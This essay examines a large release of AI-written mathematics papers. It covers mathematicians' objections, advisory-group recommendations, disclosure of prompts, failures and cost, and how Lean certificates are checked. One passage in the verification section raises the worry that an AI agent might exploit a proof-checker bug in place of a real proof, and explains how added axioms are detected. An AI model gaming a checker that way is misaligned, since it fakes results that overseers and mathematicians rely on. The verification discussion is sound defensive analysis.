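All this is a good case against secrecy, but it doesn't justify releasing 722 manuscripts on one day. OpenAI could have had people help prepare the papers, as in August, or released the results in stages, starting with those that already had a certificate. The company itself promised better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases.

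The release was also "open to everyone" only in the sense that anyone can read the papers, since only OpenAI could use the model that wrote them. More than a month later, Qué!'s *OpenAI suelta 719 papers con problemas matemáticos ya resueltos* (2026) reported that the model was still not public. Wu had tried many times to settle the question about Thompson's group with ChatGPT, and later guessed that the attempts failed because they lacked the newest model or enough computing power. If the average result really takes about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, releasing the model would greatly help people like Wu.

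### Ideas for further work

Some of the specialists most affected by the release were also among the most hopeful about learning from it. Dana Moshkovitz had complaints about the Unique Games paper, but she told Aaronson that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". She could imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, because AI could help them check those ideas and carry them out.

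Roman Sauer, who found his own method in two of the solutions, warned mathematicians against retreating to whatever they currently regard as the human part of the work, because this would leave them with an ever smaller role. He said they should instead "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician does.

The Fields medallist Terence Tao has described what this larger role might be, and *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, builds on his distinction between proof scarcity and proof abundance. When proofs of hard theorems were rare, universities and journals rewarded people for finding them. But solving problems was always partly a stand-in for other aims, such as insight and new concepts. If AI makes proofs plentiful, mathematicians can spend more time explaining results and exploring the mathematics around them. *Following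 the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed new opportunities of this kind in November, including for "AI vegans", mathematicians who avoid the technology.

There is already some evidence that people can build on the release. Leech and colleagues found that four other manuscripts in the collection cite the quasi-Riemann theorem, though the same model wrote them. Better evidence comes from follow-up work by outsiders, such as Kim and Lodha's short proof about Thompson's group and Pass's explicit method for matrix multiplication. In other cases, including Harjas Sandhu's hyperbolic group, AI did part of the follow-up.

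These examples concern a few prominent families, and several of their proofs are short or use familiar methods. Whether the rest of the collection will be as fruitful depends on how much of it people manage to understand. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, agreed that mathematicians had learnt "a lot of new facts", but he expected the papers to take a while to digest and insisted that the goal must always be human understanding. To support this, OpenAI promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results, but its announcement gave no dates or budget.

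## The case against the release: harm to mathematics as a profession and a community

The main objections to the release concern its effect on mathematicians, and most apply whether or not the proofs are right. People had been making similar complaints about single results since the summer, but after the October release they began to worry about whole fields.

### Open problems as a shared resource

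In Proofs and Prompts' collection of first reactions, Henry Wilton, professor of topology and group theory at Cambridge, describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians have developed over decades or centuries. "The value they have is the value we have given them", he says. The problems give research its structure and long-term goals, and mathematicians measure progress against them.

Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, agrees in an interview covered by The Korea Daily's *AI Math Challenges* (2026). She compares hard problems to "lighthouses" that guide research, and counts the methods people find on the way as achievements too. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann theorem, for example, uses tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł developed while working on a different question. If an AI had answered that question first, they might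 never have developed those tools.

Mathematicians can no longer use a problem as a guide once it is solved, although the solution often raises new questions. Open problems also remain, since most of those OpenAI tried led to no published result. But the losses are uneven. A doctoral student in group theory, where Wu found almost all the major problems on the list, now has to choose a topic to work on for several years without knowing which of the remaining problems the next model will solve.

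Wilton also objects to the speed of the release. He writes that AI was always going to be a shock, but that the release was "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". He says OpenAI damages the community's norms by naming no authors, which implies that mathematics is no longer a human activity, and by not submitting the papers to journals, which makes it harder for others to absorb them. He also complains that OpenAI did not disclose failure rates and that the models learned from mathematicians' freely available papers.

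Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London supported publishing the manuscripts before anyone had checked or understood them all, because he said people waste effort if they keep working on a theorem that already has a proof. 王 (2026) reports his view in *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*, a Chinese article based on coverage in Nature. OpenAI could have named all the solved problems at once and published the proofs in stages, which would have avoided this waste and still given universities more time to adjust. Its September statement gave no details, so everyone had to guess which problems had been solved.

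### The Mathathon letter

Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and elsewhere made the same complaint in September, a month before the release, when they signed the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. The Caltech Mathathon was due to start on 30 October. Participants, including undergraduates, would have about forty hours to solve open research problems by prompting AI models, with $2 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

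The first four signatories, beginning with Tasmin Chu, were doctoral students at Caltech. Wilton, Roman Sauer, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze also signed. Chu had written about OpenAI's August results in the essay *Mathematicians need to act*. Chu works on percolation and had never worked on sofic groups, the subject of the best-known August result, but wrote that the news "ruined my morning". The low cost of the ten results stood out most.

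The signatories' main argument is that AI companies take the prestige of a new result and leave mathematicians to check and explain it without pay or credit. They call this research misconduct and cite a Scientific American article on the August release. Mathematicians who prove a theorem normally give talks, explain their methods, train students and try not to overtake someone who is about to finish a proof. When an AI company announces a result first, mathematicians close to proving it may have to abandon their projects, and any insights from their different approaches could be lost.

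Part of the letter was soon out of date. The signatories called the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious", but within weeks OpenAI published hundreds of results, most of which had taken a few hours each. They also objected that research cannot depend on every mathematician receiving $20,000 in AI credits. The typical October result needed far less computing than $20,000 would buy, so access to the best model is now a bigger source of inequality than the cost of running it.

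Some of the signatories had earlier suggested ways to restructure the Mathathon. They found the organisers' responses inadequate and asked them to suspend the event. The letter did not slow the companies down. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts more than three weeks before the Mathathon was due to begin, doing on a far larger scale what the signatories had feared from a student competition.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

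The strongest condemnation came the day after the release from a new campaign group, the Association for Human Mathematics. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog, calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and denies that it advances mathematics. The group urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and to return to a science centred on human understanding. It also asks mathematicians and the public to be sceptical of this way of publishing.

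The objection that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" makes more sense as a complaint about who decides than as a literal one. OpenAI chose the problems, the method and the date, and mathematicians have to live with the consequences. Taken literally, the objection is easy to mock, because nobody needs permission to work on an open problem, and mathematicians publicise such problems so that others will try them. The advisory group surveyed mathematicians in September and received more than 600 replies, but it asked how AI companies should release results, and the model had already produced many of the results by then.

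The association also relies on the advisory group's guidelines of 29 September, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), in which the group begins by asking AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". The association accuses OpenAI of ignoring this request, which it calls the group's central premise. The group then explains how a company should release any significant results it has, and OpenAI partly followed that advice.

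The evidence on the request itself favours the association. Several of the main manuscripts are dated after 29 September, although OpenAI may have found those proofs before the guidelines appeared and written them up afterwards. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 수학 난제 풀자 술렁인 수학계⋯검증 가능성 두고 논쟁* that the company also said it would continue testing its own models on advanced mathematics. The advisory group left it to the mathematical community to judge how far OpenAI had followed the group's recommendations.

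The claim that the release does not advance mathematics is weaker. If progress means human understanding, a theorem counts as progress once specialists understand it. Specialists have already worked out the main ideas behind the quasi-Riemann theorem and the result on Thompson's group.

By November the Association for Human Mathematics was more concerned with political power than with research norms. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a response to Levent Alpöge's proof, describes AI programs that investigate deep mathematical questions as "instruments of power in scientific research" and demands democratic oversight of the companies that own them. The association also objected that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, and that nobody could reasonably take responsibility for it. The Lean and Mathlib communities resolved the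 first objection a day later by certifying the result for the zeta function. Certification does not address the second. Mathematicians ordinarily answer questions about their papers and correct them, and the association doubts that anyone can do this for a proof no person understands.

### Open problems as tests for AI models

OpenAI chose the problems to test its models, not to answer the questions mathematicians most needed answered. Drawing on the company's own description, 川勝 (2026), in *数学の難問はAIの「性能試験のついで」に解かれていた*, an article on a Japanese science site, explains that the models had reached the top of the scale on existing mathematics tests. The article compares this to a class in which every pupil scores 100, so the teacher can no longer rank them. OpenAI therefore turned to problems that nobody had solved, and the manuscripts were a by-product. A company spokesperson similarly told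 Nature that OpenAI tests its models on difficult research questions because it wants to build powerful tools for scientists.

Twenty-five Fields medallists had objected to this practice on 11 September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, in a statement titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true and false statements ever faster could destroy the soil in which new ideas grow, according to 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. Sang-il Oum, who works on discrete mathematics at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told the same reporter that trying many problems at once and solving a few of them could cut off the field's young shoots and leave a wasteland. The October release closely matches the practice he described. Oum said mathematicians traditionally take their time over a finished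 paper, developing it further and then lecturing on it so others can benefit.

In Japan, ビジネス+IT's *「OpenAIとの協力を停止せよ」人間中心とAI共存で数学界対立* reported the association's call to stop working with OpenAI and described a field divided between keeping people at the centre and coexisting with AI. In August, before the release, Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, described theorems and proofs as the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding as its product in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He considers mathematicians' anxiety legitimate but directed at the wrong loss. On this view, an AI that produces theorems takes away nothing essential, as long as people continue the work that leads to understanding. But universities and journals mostly reward theorems and proofs.

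In its September *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics but also raised questions about authorship, credit and access to the tools.

### Students and careers

Hugo Duminil-Copin told colleagues at the French Mathematical Society that "all the avenues of research I had are now gone", according to *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, an AFP report in Japan Today. IBTimes UK quotes him as saying the release had "annihilated" his field, and reports his concern that the technology could undermine research careers. His reference count of 87 is the seventh highest of any author in DePue's *Cited by AGI*, so the model cited the field extensively as well as solving problems in it. Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, can look for new questions from a secure position, but a doctoral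 student usually has one main problem, a few years of funding and then a hiring committee that wants to see results.

Tristan Buckmaster told CNBC on 8 October that the release had ruined the careers of young mathematicians, The Korea Daily reports. That was two days after the release, too early to know, and Buckmaster was already in a dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes. There is better evidence that the release disrupted individual projects. Nature found mathematicians complaining on social media that OpenAI had published their research before they could. Even Alpöge, who celebrated the release, expected some people to end projects early, with regrettable consequences. 정's October article, citing The Wall Street Journal, says some mathematicians had rushed out their results for fear that an AI would produce the same results first.

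Henry Bradford is more worried about people who have not yet started in mathematics. Mathematicians need years of practice before they can contribute anything new, and he told Proofs and Prompts that "the necessary incentives may no longer exist" for bright young people to make that effort. Stéphane Mallat, who in 2025 received the gold medal of France's national research centre, the CNRS, expects some students to ask why they should bother with mathematics if AI will replace even researchers. He thinks this reasoning is completely wrong, because people will still need mathematics to think clearly, but he says teachers have to address the question.

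If fewer people train as mathematicians, the damage could last for decades. Someone has to judge which problems matter and check that a formal statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians had in mind. People learn to do this largely by doing research. In August, the mathematician Daniel Litt saw a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nobody can yet tell from student numbers whether such a loss has begun.

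Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, described a different threat in 정's September article. Students learn by getting stuck on exercises and finding their own way through. With a chatbot, they are tempted to skip this, and they usually see only one solution where several exist. Students already have access to these AI models, so the problem would exist even if OpenAI had never published the manuscripts.

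Mallat also says that mathematicians can already do many other things, unlike the farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors and had to move to the cities and retrain. This is a good answer to the fear of unemployment, but it doesn't address Duminil-Copin's complaint, because percolation theory still loses a researcher when a percolation theorist takes a job in finance. François Charles, who heads a department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, shares the concerns about doctoral training and entry into the profession, but he is not at all pessimistic about the science and wants mathematicians to be more ambitious.

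Roman Sauer, who signed the Mathathon letter and so was hardly defending the companies, similarly called for a broader idea of what a mathematician does. Nicholas Williams gives the example of working out what the good conjectures should be. But students can follow this advice only if the profession rewards them for it. Kra wants mathematicians to reconsider doctoral education, hiring and the criteria for publication, and Bradford wants them to agree on a realistic path for young scholars. Until they do, a student who spends three years explaining AI-generated proofs takes a risk that the professors recommending this work don't share.

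### Whether anyone could have held back

Scott Aaronson replies to the objectors that open problems are open to anyone, and that nobody could enforce a rule against solving them with AI. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a competitor's model, six weeks after the release, supports the second point. If OpenAI had stopped in September, another company would probably have reached many of the same results before long.

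His first point doesn't fully answer Wilton, who objects to the effects of the release more than to OpenAI's right to attempt the problems. Letting everyone fish in a common lake causes no trouble while each boat catches little, but it becomes a problem when one boat can take most of the fish in a month. Mathematics likewise never needed a limit on how many problems one group could solve, because people solved them slowly. The comparison is imperfect, since everyone can use a published theorem, but people who had planned their careers around proving it still lose their topic.

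Aaronson's argument also has little bearing on how a company should publish. OpenAI alone decided to post 722 manuscripts on one day, and later events suggest that companies do respond to criticism of such decisions. 何 (2026), in *OpenAI一口氣公開722篇論文 AI大舉進軍純數學引發學界反彈*, reports that OpenAI began to supply unprocessed research material with later findings. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to have independent scholars help verify their results, without confidentiality agreements or claims to authorship of the scholars' papers. In October the Simons Foundation, a major American funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with the two companies, including $5 million from OpenAI, to pay for tools, computing and workshops on AI-generated results. These measures do not restore research topics to students who lost them, but they address part of the Mathathon letter's complaint about unpaid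 work.

### If every proof is correct

The complaint about checking would lose most of its force. The computer scientist Ryan Williams compared the release to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a website so that it cannot serve its real users. The comparison fitted peer review well in October, when more than half of the families had no complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and, within a day, changed 14 others. Kra said she would have told a student planning such an announcement to take more time.

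Since then, AI has become much faster at checking proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents finished formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by early September, after 11 days of work, and by November could do it in 30 hours. If companies supply a certificate with every result, mathematicians will have far less unpaid checking to do.

The objections about students, incentives and shared problems remain, as does Kra's complaint that a reader who gets stuck on one of OpenAI's proofs has no author to ask. Correct proofs make some of the harm permanent, whereas a serious error in a manuscript would at least reopen the problem for the people who had been working on it. IT之家's *陶哲轩质疑OpenAI公司* (2026) summarises a post of 7 October in which Tao, who uses AI in his own research, argued that a problem can hardly become unsolved again once someone has publicly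 solved it. Tao also fears that when a company's main goal is to solve famous problems quickly, few of the simpler proofs and new collaborations that usually follow a breakthrough will appear.

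## The case for fuller disclosure: prompts, failures and cost

Some mathematicians welcome the results but want AI companies to follow rules when they publish them. Aaronson, for example, defended OpenAI's right to attempt open problems, but wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to "hold the AI companies' feet to the fire" until they behave better. People who take this view mostly want more information about what OpenAI asked the model to do, how often it failed and how much the work cost.

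### A rule from experimental science

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that people who use AI agents to prove a theorem should explain in detail how they did it, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. He said they should name the agents and the training data, publish the prompts and give the dates. Other mathematicians could then adopt the same methods, settle disputes about who was first more easily, and treat a result that came from the prompt "solve problem X" differently from one that needed human insight.

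Several readers disagreed. Andrew argued that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to document how an idea came to them. Francesco supported more openness but noted that repeating the work would require the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), which OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Woit replied that mathematicians need to know how people use the new tools before they can decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility was not the point.

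Andrew is right about the theorems, since knowing the prompts wouldn't make the quasi-Riemann proof any more or less correct. But OpenAI also said that nearly every result came from one prompt and about three hours of computing. Lean can't check those claims, and readers need a description of the experiment to judge them.

### How the advisory group arose

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published their statement against using open problems to test AI. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to its website. In The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), one member, Melanie Matchett Wood, said the group chose independence so that it could give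 any company the same advice: "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI."

The nine members are:

- François Charles (École Normale Supérieure, Paris)
- Camillo De Lellis (Institute for Advanced Study and Gran Sasso Science Institute)
- Timothy Gowers (Collège de France and Cambridge)
- Martin Hairer (EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London)
- Nikhil Srivastava (Berkeley)
- Ulrike Tillmann (Oxford)
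- Ravi Vakil (Stanford)
- Edward Witten (Institute for Advanced Study)
- Melanie Matchett Wood (Harvard)

AGMAI's members are unpaid and have no power over any company. The Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical, legal and communications support. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nobody else takes part in their discussions and that, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

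Hairer knew that AI companies could ignore the advice, and he expected them to use whatever the group said for publicity. But he thought refusing to talk to them would be worse. He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about how the companies publish results if they would not tell them how to do better, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". Jerome Buzzi, who commented on the post, doubted that the advice would help much. He argued that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help.

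Hairer was right to expect the publicity. On 6 October OpenAI announced that it had "drawn on" the group's advice, and the next day the Association for Human Mathematics complained that the company was using the group to claim legitimacy. But because the recommendations were public, anyone could compare them with what OpenAI had done.

### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI based its recommendations on its September survey of mathematicians. It says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, which may be less than half. The respondents also chose to take part, so the survey can't show what most mathematicians think.

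The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, but says that any company that has results anyway should publish them as soon as possible. In the group's view, a company that publishes proofs nobody understands yet must also help pay for the work of understanding them, but mathematicians should direct that work.

A paper that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for can follow the usual route of a preprint, journal publication and talks. Most of the detailed recommendations are for papers that nobody understands yet, and on 6 October these included nearly all of the manuscripts.

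| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and defended the practice | Not met |
| Publish significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 | Mostly met |
| Search the literature and cite the sources of related ideas | Included bibliographies and promised better citations in future | Partly met |
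| Write each proof in the style of a normal paper | Published papers, and promised better exposition in future | Partly met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of revisions | Partly met |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" | Not met |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published both for ten results | Partly met |
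| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave one average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which are formalized | Formalized the main results of 300 manuscripts and listed them | Partly met |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Gave the total number of problems | Partly met |
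| Help to pay for human understanding of the results | Promised to fund workshops and conferences | Partly met |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. The 300 formalized manuscripts are about 42% of the 719 that remained, according to Signal Desk. The group asked for formalization only "as far as possible" and allowed companies to publish first where it would cause an unacceptable delay.

OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release to find an independent host for the 722 manuscripts or rewrite them all. But AGMAI had anticipated the excuse that models can't yet write and cite as well as mathematicians, and it asked companies to do the best they could with their models anyway.

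OpenAI published only ten prompts and the total number of problems attempted, although the recommendations to release all the prompts and list the problems were among the easiest to follow. OpenAI must have had the prompts, since it had given them to the model, and publishing them would have taken far less work than formalizing a proof. The same is true of the list, so lack of time doesn't explain either omission.

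### One prompt, one agent, three hours

News reports differ slightly on how many results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes "most", while Slashdot writes "almost all". OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result measures computing, so readers can't work out from it how long the model took.

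Leech and colleagues convert the three hours into roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They stress that both ranges are very rough. At those rates, all 372 families would cost about $37,000 to $372,000.

The Navier–Stokes proof required far more. OpenAI reported that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on that problem and produced about 130 billion tokens. The whole effort, including the other problems, used about 300 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison put the cost of that total at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra.

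The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes produced 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, so a typical October result took about as much text as one of those agents produced. Even if every family took 20 million tokens, all 372 would total 7.4 billion, less than 6% of the Navier–Stokes total.

But OpenAI's average is for results, and most attempts did not produce one. If each of the 4,000 or so attempts took three hours, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 per published family. By Leech and colleagues' conversion, that is about $1,100 to $10,800 per family. This is still little money for solving an old problem, but more than ten times the cost of the successful attempts alone.

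OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to obtain the quasi-Riemann proof or the Hodge result for CM abelian varieties. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the quasi-Riemann proof needed far more than three hours of computing. That is plausible for a 199-page paper, but the known difference from the standard procedure is that a person edited the manuscript for readability, which needs no extra computing. OpenAI has not published a separate figure for the proof, so outsiders cannot tell what its best-known October result cost.

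### The ten prompts and reasoning summaries

OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for the same ten results, less than 3% of the families. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces". A trace would be the text the model produced as it worked, including its mistakes and dead ends. A summary omits most of this, so a reader can't tell which ideas the model tried first or when it found the one that worked.

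The advisory group had asked only for a summarized chain of thought, so OpenAI followed its recommendations on this point for the ten results. The group also "strongly encouraged" companies to publish the model's first version of each proof, before anyone had cleaned it up.

Prompts matter because a person who suggests a method in one deserves part of the credit. One of Woit's readers, Deane, suspected that OpenAI kept its prompts private to present the model as needing no human guidance. There is some evidence against this. Tristan Buckmaster, who was in dispute with OpenAI at the time, wrote that the company had told him the model "had simply been given the problem statement" for Navier–Stokes. The prompt that led to the Unique Games theorem did not mention the conjecture as the goal.

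Publishing the remaining prompts would be the simplest way for OpenAI to show that they were as plain as the ones it has already published. Until it does, readers have to take its word for more than 97% of the families.

### The success rate

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9.3%. This figure is rough because one family can answer several related questions, so the model may have solved more than 372 problems.

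By Leech and colleagues' count, about 234 of the families contain a full solution, which is 5.9% of 4,000. Adding the families that settle special cases brings the total to about 335, or 8.4%. Any serious error in a manuscript without a Lean certificate would lower these rates.

The published result was also not always an answer to the question in the prompt. In the Unique Games case, the model proved something more general than OpenAI had asked for. If other attempts also departed from their prompts, some published families may not correspond to any of the 4,000 problems.

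Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with one of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a post by Elliot Glazer. At that rate, 4,000 problems would have led to 1,800 families. A success rate depends on how hard the problems are and how much computing each one gets, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. Suppose a company first tries 100 problems that look within reach and solves 45, then tries 3,900 harder ones and solves 327. Its overall rate falls from 45% to 9.3% with the same model. Something like this probably explains the difference, but nobody can confirm it without a description of both sets of problems.

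When OpenAI released ten results in August, it didn't publish the total number of problems it had tried. Willison pointed out that day that there was no word on how many it had tried without success. A month later, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. The rumour has no known source, but nobody could correct it without an official figure. Publishing a total in October was an improvement, although that total can't be used to measure how much the models improved between the two releases.

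### What the list of failures would show

A total doesn't show which fields the model is strong or weak in. The release has 40 families in theoretical computer science, for example. If OpenAI tried 200 problems in that field, the model succeeded with 20% of them, but if it tried 1,000, the rate was 4%. Without the number of attempts in each field, readers who see many results in one can't tell whether the model is good at it or OpenAI gave it more problems.

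They also don't know how OpenAI chose the problems. A company can raise its success rate by leaving out questions that experts consider hopeless, or it can include them all in the hope of famous results. This is why AGMAI asked how many problems "of comparable difficulty" the model had failed to solve. Many failures on minor puzzles would mean something different from the same number on famous conjectures.

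Nor does a single prompt to a single agent necessarily mean a single try. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a certain problem. If the company runs 100 agents separately with the same prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a company ran a model many times on a problem and only one run succeeded, it could truthfully report that one prompt to one agent solved the problem, but a mathematician who ran the model once would almost certainly fail to solve it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI reported results this way on a large scale. A list of attempts, with the number of runs for each problem, would show whether it did.

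The list would also help doctoral students choose a topic, because they could see which problems the model had already tried and failed to solve. The next model might solve a problem that this one failed to solve in September, but knowing about the failure is still better than guessing. Unsuccessful attempts may also contain partial results or show that an obvious method doesn't work, which mathematicians usually have to find out for themselves.

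People rarely publish their own failed attempts, and Michael Bussmann, another of Woit's readers, asked why mathematicians should demand more of an AI model than of each other. One reason is the number of attempts. A mathematician who spends five years on one problem doesn't need to explain how they selected it from 4,000. But when a company makes thousands of attempts and publishes only the successes to show what its model can do, the failures are also evidence of the model's ability.

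### Disclosure since October

OpenAI has since supplied raw research material with some later results and agreed to let outside scholars help verify its findings. These steps respond to the advisory group's requests, but the October release still lacks the prompts and a list of failures.

Mathematicians also continued to ask for a say in how they work with the companies. Thirty-two of them, from universities, government and industry, met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with the mathematical community setting the direction. It also calls on the community to build its own connected collections of mathematical results. The Association for Human Mathematics, by contrast, had urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

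OpenAI said in October that it was looking for a community-run host, but on 23 November it was still adding papers to its own GitHub repository. One paper added that day proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n × n table. The similar-looking determinant needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications, and the theorem shows that the permanent needs more. Anthropic had published its own proof, with a slightly stronger bound, earlier the same day.

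Both companies also continued to test unreleased models on famous problems. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, notes that Levent Alpöge used internal Claude models to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The advisory group's first request has therefore had little visible effect on either company, although it may be the most important one. If OpenAI had used a public model, mathematicians could have run the problems on it and estimated the success rate without the company's help.

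On 6 October OpenAI said it was working towards releasing the model behind the results, but more than a month later, according to Qué!, it was still not public. OpenAI did not name the model in the announcement, so even if the company releases it, outsiders may not be able to tell that it is the same one.

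## Are the proofs correct?

Checking a proof does not require knowing which model wrote it or how many other problems that model failed to solve. A computer has already checked the reasoning in part of the October release. For the rest, readers depend on specialists and on OpenAI's own checks, which missed an error in at least one manuscript.

### What a computer checks

Formalizing a long proof used to take a great deal of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines of code. In 2026 AI took over most of this labour.

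Lean's rules come from type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "whole number". The software rejects expressions that combine types in forbidden ways. Most mathematicians work with set theory instead. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate between the two, provided set theory also includes certain extremely large infinite sets. A theorem in Lean is therefore about the same mathematics as a theorem in a journal.

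The kernel, a small program inside Lean, has to accept every proof. A correct kernel won't accept a false theorem, even if the AI makes a mistake, but a bug in the kernel could let one through. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that people found very few serious bugs of this kind for many years. Discoveries then spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding these bugs. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

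The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. If several checkers accept a proof, an error in the reasoning is very unlikely, but people still have to establish what the code proves and what it assumes.

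In August, Tao warned in *Palomar* (2026) that evaluating a Lean proof is hard for anyone who is not an expert in Lean, and announced a public registry of verified mathematics meant to help. Kevin Buzzard, who has spent years teaching mathematicians to use Lean, set out four tests for AI-generated code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement must match the theorem in the paper, the code must compile, it must prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof must be valid.

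### The nine lines of the quasi-Riemann theorem

In ordinary notation, OpenAI's theorem about the zeta function is that, for every complex number s,

if Re(s) > 7/8, then ζ(s) ≠ 0,

where Re(s) is the real part of s. The Lean version takes nine lines. A reader has to confirm that ζ is the usual zeta function, that the inequality points the right way and that the number is correct.

The first point is easy because the statement uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts check by hand. However, functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib sets ζ(1) to about −0.98, although the actual zeta function is infinite there. If Mathlib had used 0 instead, the formal theorem would be false at s = 1 for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

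Some mistakes in a statement show up because they make it impossible to prove. When Lean divides whole numbers it rounds down, so 7/8 becomes 0 if the author forgets to specify real numbers. The theorem would then be that zeta has no zeros with positive real part, which is false because it has zeros with real part 1/2. Buzzard gives a similar example with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If the author states it for Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, then a = b = c = 0 is a solution, so the statement compiles but cannot be proved.

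Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous. With a typo of 8/7 for 7/8, the statement would follow from Euler's product, which has no zeros where the real part is above 1. Lean would accept a proof of this long-known fact, and only a person reading the statement could notice that it wasn't the new theorem.

A GitHub user, davegoldblatt, did the outside replication of the Lean check that Leech and colleagues mention. The certificate's results about other L-functions need their own definitions, which a reader also has to check.

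Other subjects need much longer statements. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, submitted to a collection run by Google DeepMind, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The library doesn't yet define the cycle class map, for instance, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller variety inside a larger one. In November, the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

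### Looking for extra assumptions

An author can also add an axiom to a Lean file. Someone could declare the quasi-Riemann theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and the file would compile. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for this. Steps marked "sorry" show up in the same list.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports that the five main theorems of the November proof depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, byte for byte. This rules out the possibility that someone changed the library's definition of zeta while leaving the theorem's statement unchanged. An independently written checker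 then accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

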